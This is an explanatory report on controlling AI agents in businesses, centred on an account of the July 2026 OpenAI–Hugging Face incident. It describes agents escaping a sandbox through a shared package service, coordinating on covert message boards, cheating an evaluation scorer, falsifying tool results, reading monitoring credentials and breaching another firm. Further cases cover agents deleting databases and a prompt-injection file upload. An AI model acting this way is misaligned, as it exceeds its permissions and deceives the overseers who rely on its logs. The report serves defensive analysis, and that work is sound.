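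Reversible actions give people time to notice a mistake. Claude Cowork can open a folder in a mode that allows reading and writing but not deleting. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes a case where that mode might have helped, in which the agent had access to a production server. The folder would also need to keep old versions, because an agent can destroy a file by overwriting it. The company can easily cancel the invoice agent's payments until someone releases them, but it can't take back a leaked supplier list, so it should rely on preventing leaks.

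### Which controls would have stopped real incidents

In April 2026, a programming agent at a startup called PocketOS was doing a routine task. Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, writes that the agent found an access key in the company's code, used it to reach the live database, and deleted the database and its backups. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, appears to report the same incident.

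Three months later, an agent running on Claude Opus 5 destroyed a live database it had mistaken for a test copy. Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (in Russian) that backups saved only part of the data, and blames the unrestricted permissions the developer had given the agent.

Someone showed Anthropic that a malicious file in a Claude Cowork user's folder could make the agent upload the user's other files to an attacker's Anthropic account. The network filter allowed the upload because the agent has to contact Anthropic's servers to work. Anthropic says that "the sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated". It fixed the flaw by making the filter check whose account each request uses.

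The table sorts these three cases along with the shared branches and the Replit agent that deleted a live database in 2025 after being told to change nothing.

| Incident | Kind of harm | Control that would probably have stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| Replit's deleted database | Misuse within access or honest error, depending on why the agent ran the command | Read-only access to the live database until the instruction was lifted |
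| PocketOS's deleted database and backups | Boundary breach, using a key that nobody had given the agent for the task | No keys in code the agent can read, and no network route to the live database |
| Live database mistaken for a test copy | Honest error | A login that works only on the test copy |
| Deletion of shared branches | Misuse within access, if the user meant only local copies | A question to the user before any deletion on the shared server |
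| Claude Cowork's file upload | Hijacked agent | A filter that checks the account as well as the address |

Better isolation would probably have prevented four of the five incidents, because the agent had or could obtain access that its task didn't need. PocketOS could also have kept its backups under a separate account that the key couldn't access. The exception is the incident with the shared branches. An agent tidying a project needs to delete things, and only the user knew which ones it should delete.

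This small set of cases probably makes isolation look better than it is. A deleted database is obvious within minutes and makes a good news story. An agent's payment to the wrong Harlow may go unnoticed until a supplier complains, and journalists are unlikely to hear about it.

### Which harms remain

A boundary without flaws can keep an agent from reaching anything its job doesn't require. This protection matters most when a harmful request would pass every other check. In February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine work but told it to send login credentials to an outside address. Claude Code sent them in 24 of 25 repeat runs. Anthropic explains that its model-level defences check for actions the user didn't ask for, and this instruction came from the user. A block on outside connections would have stopped every attempt.

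When an agent is hijacked or makes a mistake but stays within its permissions, a boundary can only reduce the damage. A supplier list stops a forged email from redirecting a payment, a cap limits how many bad payments the agent can prepare, and separate backups make deleted data recoverable. The remaining damage depends on how narrow the agent's job is and how soon somebody notices the problem.

Isolation does not prevent an agent from choosing wrongly among the actions that the policy has to allow. The payment to Harlow Packaging is one example. Another is a monthly report in which the agent tells the finance director that every invoice has a delivery note when 40 do not. Writing the report is part of the agent's job, so the company will find the false statement only if someone checks it against the warehouse's records.

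## How both kinds of control performed in the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their isolated environment and broke into systems at OpenAI and Hugging Face. Flaws in the isolation and warnings that people didn't act on both contributed. OpenAI relied on isolation and monitoring, so the incident tested both kinds of control, though under conditions that few companies will reproduce.

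### What the agents were trying to do

The agents were working on ExploitGym, an evaluation in which an agent has to attack a piece of software through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden string called a flag. OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it ran the evaluation without safeguards that its customers' agents normally have: the classifiers that block hacking, its usual production instructions, and the second model that reviews risky actions.

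Much of the public evidence about the agents' behaviour comes from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, carried out the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They found that about 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use.

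Some of the tasks were probably impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the incident. The agents rarely gave up, and many looked for ways to cheat instead. Redwood researcher Greenblatt (2026) writes in the summary *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they had a universal cheat within four hours.

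The agents could have submitted the flags and received full marks, because OpenAI's scorer did not check how they had obtained them. But they had read the ExploitGym paper online and believed that the scorer would check. They spent days trying to fool it, and METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked.

### Eight weeks of warnings and decisions

The table follows OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August.

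| Date in 2026 | What happened | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission | The runs continued |
| 27 June | A security tool detected agents scanning the internal network | Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and the message board, and on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
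| 5 July | After the agents had overloaded a shared service, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it | OpenAI took the service offline, revoked credentials and rebuilt it |
| 7 July | OpenAI had blocked the route it knew about | It restarted the evaluations |
| 8–10 July | Agents regained internet access, set up a new message board and found Hugging Face users' credentials exposed online | OpenAI did not notice |
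| 11–13 July | Agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face production servers and downloaded four private code repositories | Hugging Face cut off their access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion | OpenAI contacted it the next day, as a customer concerned about its own data |
| 19 July | Agents took over part of OpenAI's research infrastructure, and a security tool raised an alert | OpenAI began stopping ExploitGym runs |
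| 20–21 July | OpenAI connected its agents to the intrusion | It told Hugging Face on 20 July and the public on 21 July |

Hugging Face responded much faster than OpenAI, shutting the agents out about two days after they first obtained secrets from its servers. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the company's own AI with much of the detection and analysis. But safeguards also hindered the defenders. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reports that leading commercial models refused to help analyse the attack, so Hugging Face used another model, GLM.

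OpenAI took longer to stop all of its own agents. It reported that all workloads on the research model's family had been shut down by 23 July, stopped training and using the model on 25 July, and then found on 29 July that one more version was still running.

### Why the boundary failed

OpenAI intended its isolation to keep agents off the internet unless their task required access, and to separate agents working on different tasks. Each agent ran in its own container, with separate controls on its network access.

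The agents still had to install software, so OpenAI let them get it from an internal package service, which was safer than letting them contact public websites. But the service could reach the internet, and many agents used it with the same credential. It was therefore part of the trusted computing base, and a flaw in it could defeat both protections.

The separation between agents failed first. OpenAI had given the agents a credential that let them write to the package service, and they used it to leave notes there. On 12 May, one asked other agents for a missing file. This was misuse within access, because the agents did not have to break anything. Agents later committed a boundary breach when they exploited flaws in the service to reach the internet and then Hugging Face.

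The Stack, a technology news site, reports that OpenAI engineer Abhishek Bhardwaj described a similar risk in a public talk on 1 July. He warned that an overzealous model might try to take control of its machine, and he recommended small virtual machines as sandboxes. The Stack concludes that OpenAI strengthened the sandbox but neglected a route out of it. That is mostly right, but OpenAI's later report also describes weaknesses in the sandbox itself. On 9 July, two agents gained full control inside the virtual machines that hosted their sandboxes. OpenAI did not require every workload in that research environment to use the kind of virtual machine Bhardwaj had recommended until 20 July.

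Some of the boundary controls worked. When one of those two agents tried to connect to the internet directly, the network controls blocked it, so it went through the package service instead. The repair after 5 July had also blocked the route that responders knew about, but the rebuilt service still stood between the agents and the internet, and it had other flaws that nobody at OpenAI had found. Agents were online again just after midnight on 8 July, about three hours after the earliest of the July runs that METR examined.

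Jason Keirstead of LangGuard AI told The Stack that the agents never needed a service that could fetch packages on request. People, or other agents, could have placed approved packages in a read-only store. The store would have needed no internet connection while the agents were running, and the agents could not have left notes in it. Researchers would have had to wait whenever a task needed a package that was not there, but that delay seems acceptable when agents have been instructed to hack software.

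### Why the warnings did not stop it

Conventional security tools raised alerts on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July, so Keirstead was too harsh when he suggested in July that OpenAI had no monitoring in this environment. But OpenAI does not describe any alert between 8 and 13 July, when the agents prepared and carried out the attack on Hugging Face.

OpenAI also had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down as it works. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), these monitors covered many training runs and most internal use of programming agents, but did not run on these evaluations. The agents' reasoning contained plenty that the monitors could have flagged. For example, one agent noted that it was attacking Hugging Face with a leaked token and that this was "arguably unauthorized", then continued because of its goal.

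OpenAI estimates that the reasoning monitors it deployed after the incident would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. Its researchers knew what kind of behaviour to look for when it deployed them, so the estimate doesn't show what the earlier monitors would have caught in July. The estimate also covers only the alert, not whether staff would have acted on it. On 27 June, staff received an alert, traced it to the right evaluation and let the run continue.

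Information also failed to reach the people who could act on it. OpenAI says the leaders handling the July response did not know about the message board or appreciate its importance, although one team had seen agents using it in May and responders had found it again in June. Managers also ignored or withheld warnings in several of the human insider cases, but in this incident the larger problem seems to have been that nobody put the separate observations together.

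There may also have been commercial pressure. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, quotes a New York Times report that two employees told executives months before the incident that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The employees said executives replied that the tests had to go ahead quickly so that the models could be released on time. The employees are anonymous, but the newspaper saw their messages.

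Some kinds of monitoring could have failed because so many agents took part. When the attack began, 533 agents had been on the message board for at least four hours, and more than 90% of them joined in. A filter like Google's, which removes events that several colleagues share, might have discarded much of the evidence.

Agents also tampered with records. METR found clear signs of falsified tool results in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts, all of them small tests. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that ultimately reach its graders and monitors. These accounts are hard to reconcile, because METR got its transcripts from OpenAI. Neither account describes agents disguising their reasoning, which is encouraging for monitoring that relies on reading it.

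On 19 July, agents read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's systems. Axios reported that these included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. An agent with such credentials might be able to interfere with the tool, so monitoring needs its own security boundary.

### How the agents organised themselves

METR's investigators counted about 1,200 agents on the main message board between 8 and 13 July. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack. The agents had been working on separate tasks, and OpenAI had not set them up as a team.

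The agents divided up the work much as people might. One became a coordinator and sent roughly 10% of all assignments while it was active. In a sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that originated with it. Some agents became recruiters. They looked for others with little budget left and persuaded them to run experiments that might help the group, at the risk of failing their own tasks.

The agents also adopted signals such as "HOLD" and "VETO" to avoid interfering with one another, but these signals sometimes weakened an agent's restraint. OpenAI describes one agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's system until another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and ran the code. This resembles a hijacking, except that the instruction came from another of OpenAI's own agents. Other agents refused to take part, and a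 few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

An investigator who examined each transcript separately could easily have missed how the agents were organised. The agent that found the Hugging Face credentials was following up another agent's request, and hundreds of others later used what it had started. Monitoring therefore has to connect activity across agents as well as across time.

The investigation had important limits. OpenAI set the dates it covered and could redact confidential material, and the agreed scope excluded the safeguards, OpenAI's response and its planned remedies. METR therefore can't confirm OpenAI's claims about its monitors. The investigators had six days on site and far more text than they could read, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, for much of the analysis. They acknowledge they might not have noticed if it had misled them.

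### The effect of the production setup

After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often agents compromise infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. Using ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software could reduce that rate by a factor of more than 100, and the setup for Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, gave a similar result. OpenAI also ran its action reviewer on records from the incident and found that the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested.

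These were preliminary experiments by the company whose safeguards were in question. The hundredfold figure is a ratio, so it doesn't show how many agents would still misbehave. If 10% of 10,000 agents would attack infrastructure in the evaluation setup, the production setup would cut their number from 1,000 to about 10. That is a large improvement, but ten might still have been enough to cause the July incident, in which a single agent started the main message board and a single agent found the Hugging Face credentials.

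Clear instructions aren't specific to either approach. Nothing enforces them, but the experiment is good evidence that they are worth using in addition to a boundary.

### The remedies

OpenAI's main changes fall fairly neatly under the two models, apart from the changes to training.

| Remedy | Model | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Run risky code in virtual machines, with two independent layers of network control | Isolation | One flawed service could undo the network restrictions |
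| Isolate, restrict or replace shared services | Isolation | The package service connected agents to one another and to the internet |
| Use AI models to test the boundary continuously | Isolation | The agents found flaws before OpenAI did |
| Require reasoning monitors for training and evaluations with tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol | Insider | The monitors did not cover these evaluations |
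| Pause the activity if responders can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false | Insider | Staff let the run continue on 27 June |
| Specify who must respond, who can stop a run and who can approve a restart | Insider | Warnings did not reach the people in charge |
| Train agents to stop when a task is broken and to distrust unauthorised instructions | Neither | Agents persisted with impossible tasks and followed one another |

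The 30-minute rule makes pausing a run the default when responders are unsure, whereas previously the default was to let it continue. The alert of 27 June was genuine, so the rule would have required a pause if OpenAI had classed the alert as severe.

Thirty minutes can still be too long. On 11 July, an agent first obtained secrets from a Hugging Face server at 04:38 UTC, and by 05:04 an agent had posted working credentials on the message board. But the agents ran no commands on Hugging Face's servers until 16:07, so a pause within an hour of 04:38 would probably have prevented most of the damage. OpenAI is also working on software to end an evaluation if nobody answers an alert, which would turn part of the insider programme into an automatic limit.

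Making it clearer who has authority over restarts may matter as much as faster alerts. On 7 July OpenAI had fixed a known flaw but had not established why agents were attacking the service or what they had been using it for. An employee caught with a colleague's password would normally have to explain why before getting their own access back.

### Outside criticism

In *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) reject the idea that the agents went rogue. They describe a 64-day series of operational failures, from the observations in May to the final shutdown, and argue that investigators should start with management's decisions. They add that OpenAI fired three researchers who had raised alarms about its internal processes. By November, a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general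 were investigating the incident.

Nguyen and colleagues' argument about responsibility is convincing, because OpenAI chose the safeguards, received the alerts and approved the restart. The models' behaviour still matters, because knowing that agents persisted with impossible tasks and took orders from one another helps a company decide what to fix. Nguyen and colleagues also link METR's figures of 1,200 agents and 70,000 messages to the alert of 27 June. Those figures describe the board that agents set up on 8 July, so they can't show how much staff could have seen in June.

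Other critics doubt that the public knows how large the problem is. Nolan (2026) reports that OpenAI did not disclose an earlier incident, in which a swarm of its agents hijacked a German wiki in much the same way. Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) wrote to OpenAI about this wider activity and about reports that the company had restricted independent auditing. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, find the limits of the investigation more alarming than its details. METR, however, describes OpenAI's researchers as forthcoming and says the company twice invited the investigators back to examine more data. Both accounts can be true, since OpenAI could share evidence about its agents freely while keeping its own decisions out of scope.

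### What carries over to ordinary business agents

OpenAI calls the incident an "outlier scenario", and several conditions were unusual. The agents had instructions to hack something, many had impossible tasks, and some had enough computing budget to work for days. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents at once without its normal safeguards. A company can't use the incident to estimate how often its invoice agent will attack another firm. It also can't conclude that one kind of control works better than the other, because OpenAI left gaps in both.

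Agents have behaved similarly in other cases. METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that their models hacked real systems during pre-release testing.

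*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case closer to ordinary business use, in which an OpenAI model for long tasks took unwanted actions during limited use by the company's own staff. Earlier tests had not caught these failures. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests, added monitoring of whole runs and gave users more control, then restored limited access. This is roughly how an insider-threat programme should work, though OpenAI had the advantage of few users and close attention.

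Weaknesses in shared services can also cause trouble outside hacking evaluations. In the invoice company's design, the gateway holds the bank token and sits between the agent and everything else, much as the package service sat between OpenAI's agents and the internet. If the gateway has a flaw, the virtual machine around the agent may offer little protection. The bank should therefore enforce its own payment limit and still require a person to release each payment.

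The company should also check whether its agents can leave messages for one another. Suppose it adds a purchasing agent that keeps notes in the same folder as the invoice agent. The purchasing agent writes that small orders don't need delivery notes, meaning only its own orders for software licences. The invoice agent reads this as a general rule and starts matching invoices for boxes that never arrived. Access controls wouldn't block this, because both agents have permission to use the folder. The company could give each agent its own folder and have a person approve anything they share.

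## What governments, standards bodies and companies require

If the company takes these precautions, it will probably do so by choice. Governments and standards bodies have published a lot of advice on AI agents, but nearly all of it is voluntary. The new AI laws mostly bind the developers of the most capable models, not the firms that use them.

### The main guidance on agents

The fullest advice for organisations that use agents is the May 2026 guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners in the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. In October, after the Hugging Face incident, NIST (the US standards agency), NSA and CISA added ten practices in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). A September executive order told federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence", according to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026).

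NIST is also working on agent identity, meaning how a system can tell which agent is making a request and what that agent may do. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, February 2026) proposed a project on this. In mid-November, the project's official page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still listed its status as "Soliciting Comments".

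OWASP (2025), a non-profit software-security group, listed the ten most serious security risks of agents. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) announced a framework that MDDI, Singapore's digital ministry, issued for organisations that deploy agents. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) describes a May revision of it that covers teams of agents, agents bought from other firms, and automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily.

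| Guidance | Status in early December 2026 | What it takes from isolation | What it takes from insider programmes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian Signals Directorate and partners | Voluntary | Least privilege, sandboxes, separate environments for high-risk agents | An identity for each agent, behavioural baselines, separation of duties, human approval of high-impact actions |
| NIST, NSA and CISA | Voluntary, mainly for developers and testers | Lists of permitted network addresses, single-use machines, limits on messages between agents | Monitoring, response drills, outside auditors, checks before a restart |
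| NIST's identity project | No standard yet | Narrow permissions, sandboxes for agents on users' own machines | A separate identity for each agent, tied to whoever runs it |
| OWASP | Voluntary list of risks | Covers tool misuse and unexpected code execution | Covers identity abuse and rogue agents |
| Singapore | Voluntary | Limits on an agent's risks | Protection against automation bias |

All of this guidance combines the two traditions without settling which one an organisation should rely on more. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners instead recommend limiting agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. On a strict reading, the invoice agent wouldn't qualify, because it reads confidential email and prepares payments. The company could reply that a person releases every payment, so the agent can't cause a large loss alone.

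The same agencies suggest asking whether a repetitive task needs an agent. If most suppliers sent their invoices in one standard electronic format, ordinary software could match many of them to orders, and the agent would need to handle only the rest.

They also recommend that several agents approve actions of moderate risk, and that a person approve the riskiest ones as well. Relying on several agents is less convincing, because agreement between copies of one model would add little assurance.

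The October practices respond to several of OpenAI's failures in July. Under them, organisations should expect agents to find and exploit weaknesses often, should look for hidden ways agents could communicate, and should verify containment before restarting anything, which OpenAI had not done properly on 7 July.

These practices apply only to "control incidents", which the agencies define as incidents in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's policies or controls. They treat actions caused by prompt injection as instructed. Suppose the invoice agent tries to email the supplier list to a stranger. If the agent was following instructions hidden in an attachment, this is an ordinary cybersecurity incident. If it was trying to get a quick answer about an order, this may be a control incident. The company might have to investigate to find out which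 it was.

### Insider-threat rules still cover only people

No government appears to have extended its insider-threat rules to AI systems since Pistillo and colleagues argued for it in June. The May guidance warns that an attacker can use a compromised agent as an insider threat, but it is voluntary and came out before their memorandum.

CISA did not include agents when it revised its insider-threat guide in September. Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide With New Mitigation Advice*, says the guide is part of the agency's work on physical security and also covers violence and visitor screening. Edwards (2026), in *CISA Issues Updated Insider Threat Mitigation Guide*, says its readers are security and human-resources staff. That may be why its new material on AI is about the deception of employees. CISA gave no timetable for another revision.

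A guide that went further would still have been voluntary and couldn't have changed the 2012 national policy, whose binding rules cover only people. That gap may matter less if cybersecurity guidance fills it. The October practices already cover monitoring, evidence, shutdown and recovery, which are much of what an insider-threat programme does after an alert. But they don't require anyone to add agents to an existing programme, so the people who investigate employees may never see alerts about agents.

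### Laws and commitments for developers

The binding rules come mainly from US states. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) describes New York's and California's incident-reporting laws, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) covers Illinois, the first state to require independent audits. At the federal level, six companies have made voluntary commitments under the White House accord of 29 September. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) gives the dates.

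| Rule | Who has to follow it | Main duties | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Large developers of frontier models, the most capable kind | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, report incidents within 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |
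| Illinois' SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Have an independent audit every year | Audits begin in 2028 |
| White House accord | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, by agreement | Form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |

None of these rules bind the invoice company, which uses a model but doesn't develop one. The company is responsible for harm its agent does to suppliers, but nothing in the table specifies how to prevent that harm. It may benefit indirectly, since a developer that expects an audit has more reason to test its models carefully. But businesses that use the model may never see an incident report sent to a state government.

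The rules also leave developers largely free to choose between the two traditions. A developer can publish a framework that relies mostly on sandboxes or mostly on monitoring. Reporting deadlines give developers only a weak reason to monitor, because a company can report only what it has noticed, and one with poor monitoring may have less to report. OpenAI took about nine days to connect its agents with the attack on Hugging Face, and a 72-hour deadline would have done little to speed that up.

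New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, or 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company the law covers. Bad publicity and lawsuits are probably a stronger incentive to comply.

The accord sets earlier deadlines than the Illinois law. The six companies must hire auditors by the end of December, but minimum standards for their internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027. The auditors will therefore start without an agreed standard to check against.

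It is also unclear who should do the auditing. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports criticism that OpenAI and Anthropic rely too heavily on a few small research organisations, such as METR and Redwood Research, instead of established security firms. AI specialists are more likely to understand why an agent did something, while incident-response firms have more practice tracing how it got in, and the Hugging Face investigation needed both skills.

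### What companies do with their agents

Many companies already describe AI agents as insiders, whatever the government's definition. *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a Trellix survey of 600 chief information security officers at firms with more than 1,000 employees. Of these officers, 78% include AI agents and machine identities (accounts that software uses) in their definition of insider risk. Trellix sells security software, so it benefits if companies worry about this risk.

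Counting agents as insiders does little without a programme to manage the risk, and 52% of the companies have no insider-risk strategy in operation. If all 600 answered both questions, at least 30% count agents as insiders but have no working strategy for insiders of any kind (78 + 52 − 100). 68% of respondents said their policies don't address AI risks very well, and 63% lack a clear enough view of how employees use AI tools, so they may have agents they don't know about and can't assign owners to.

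In the vendor's survey, 95% of the companies linked an agent or other autonomous system to an insider incident in the past year. That figure includes any linked incident, however minor, and 587 of the 600 companies reported an insider incident, which suggests that they used the term broadly. On average, they attributed 72% of their incidents to people (43% to careless or accidental acts and 29% to deliberate abuse) and 28% to AI or other autonomous systems.

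The security chiefs surveyed estimated that they take about seven hours to detect an insider incident and another eight to respond, far less than the 81-day average for containment that CISA has cited. The two figures probably measure different things, since a company can respond to an incident long before containing it. The estimates also can't account for incidents that were never detected.

Whether 15 hours is fast enough depends on the agent's speed. In that time, the invoice agent would process fewer than 100 invoices at its usual rate of 100 a day, but 5,400 if it were clearing a backlog at ten seconds per invoice. In the July incident, OpenAI's agents began running commands on Hugging Face's servers about 11.5 hours after they first obtained secrets there, so a response after 15 hours would have come too late.

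Respondents most often named privacy, legal and compliance limits on monitoring as a barrier to detection (46%). These limits should be less of a problem with agents than with employees.

The way companies set up an agent's account is better evidence of their practice than their definition of an insider. NIST's *Back to the Future* describes several habits that insider-threat staff would recognise. People commonly share their own passwords with agents. Developers give agents keys that last for months and can end up in settings files or logs. Agents on a user's machine often run under that user's account.

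NIST has no product to sell and drew on public comments and discussions with the industry, but it gives no percentages. Neither NIST's account nor the published Trellix results show how many companies give each agent its own identity, a named owner and an expiry date, though NIST's description suggests that many agents lack their own identity. During an access review, a company can count how many of its own agents have all three.

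Credential expiry dates are especially important because many agents exist for only minutes. NIST points out that some organisations do not shorten the life of these agents' credentials to match. If an agent needs ten minutes to reconcile an account but its key works for a year, anyone who steals it has most of that year to use it.

### The gap between guidance and enforcement

The October practices recommend outside monitoring tools and, according to Johnson, caution against relying solely on AI to monitor AI. The same month, METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress that frontier developers relied almost entirely on AI for monitoring during testing because there was too much data for people to read. METR's own investigators relied on a model for the same reason. Both the caution and the reliance on AI are reasonable, but the guidance doesn't require developers to show what checks they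 have on their AI monitors.

Human approval has a similar problem. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want a person to approve any high-impact action, which assumes that an organisation has enough staff. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that an IT official at the US Agriculture Department no longer considers this workable after cuts. An agency short of staff could give its agents fewer risky tasks, but the department is trying to do more with AI.

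The US government also departs from advice that its own agencies helped write. CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA) signed the May guidance, which limits agents to non-sensitive tasks. The NSA is part of the Department of War, where staff can build agents that work with the department's most sensitive unclassified data. The department may have good reasons and strong safeguards, but the guidance does not require it to explain them.

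CISA has helped write much of the US advice on agents and insiders, but it has little power over the companies concerned. *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) reported in October that the agency had no visible role in the White House's AI security project. On 3 December CISA reported intrusions involving AI agents across government and critical infrastructure, and urged organisations to tighten access controls and settle authorisation in advance (Eddy, 2026, *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*).

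For a company that only uses agents, enforcement usually comes after harm has occurred, when a supplier sues or a regulator investigates. Before then, an insurer, a large customer or a financial auditor might ask whether the invoice agent has its own account and who reads its alerts. If none of them asks, the company can leave both questions unanswered without breaking any of the AI rules above.
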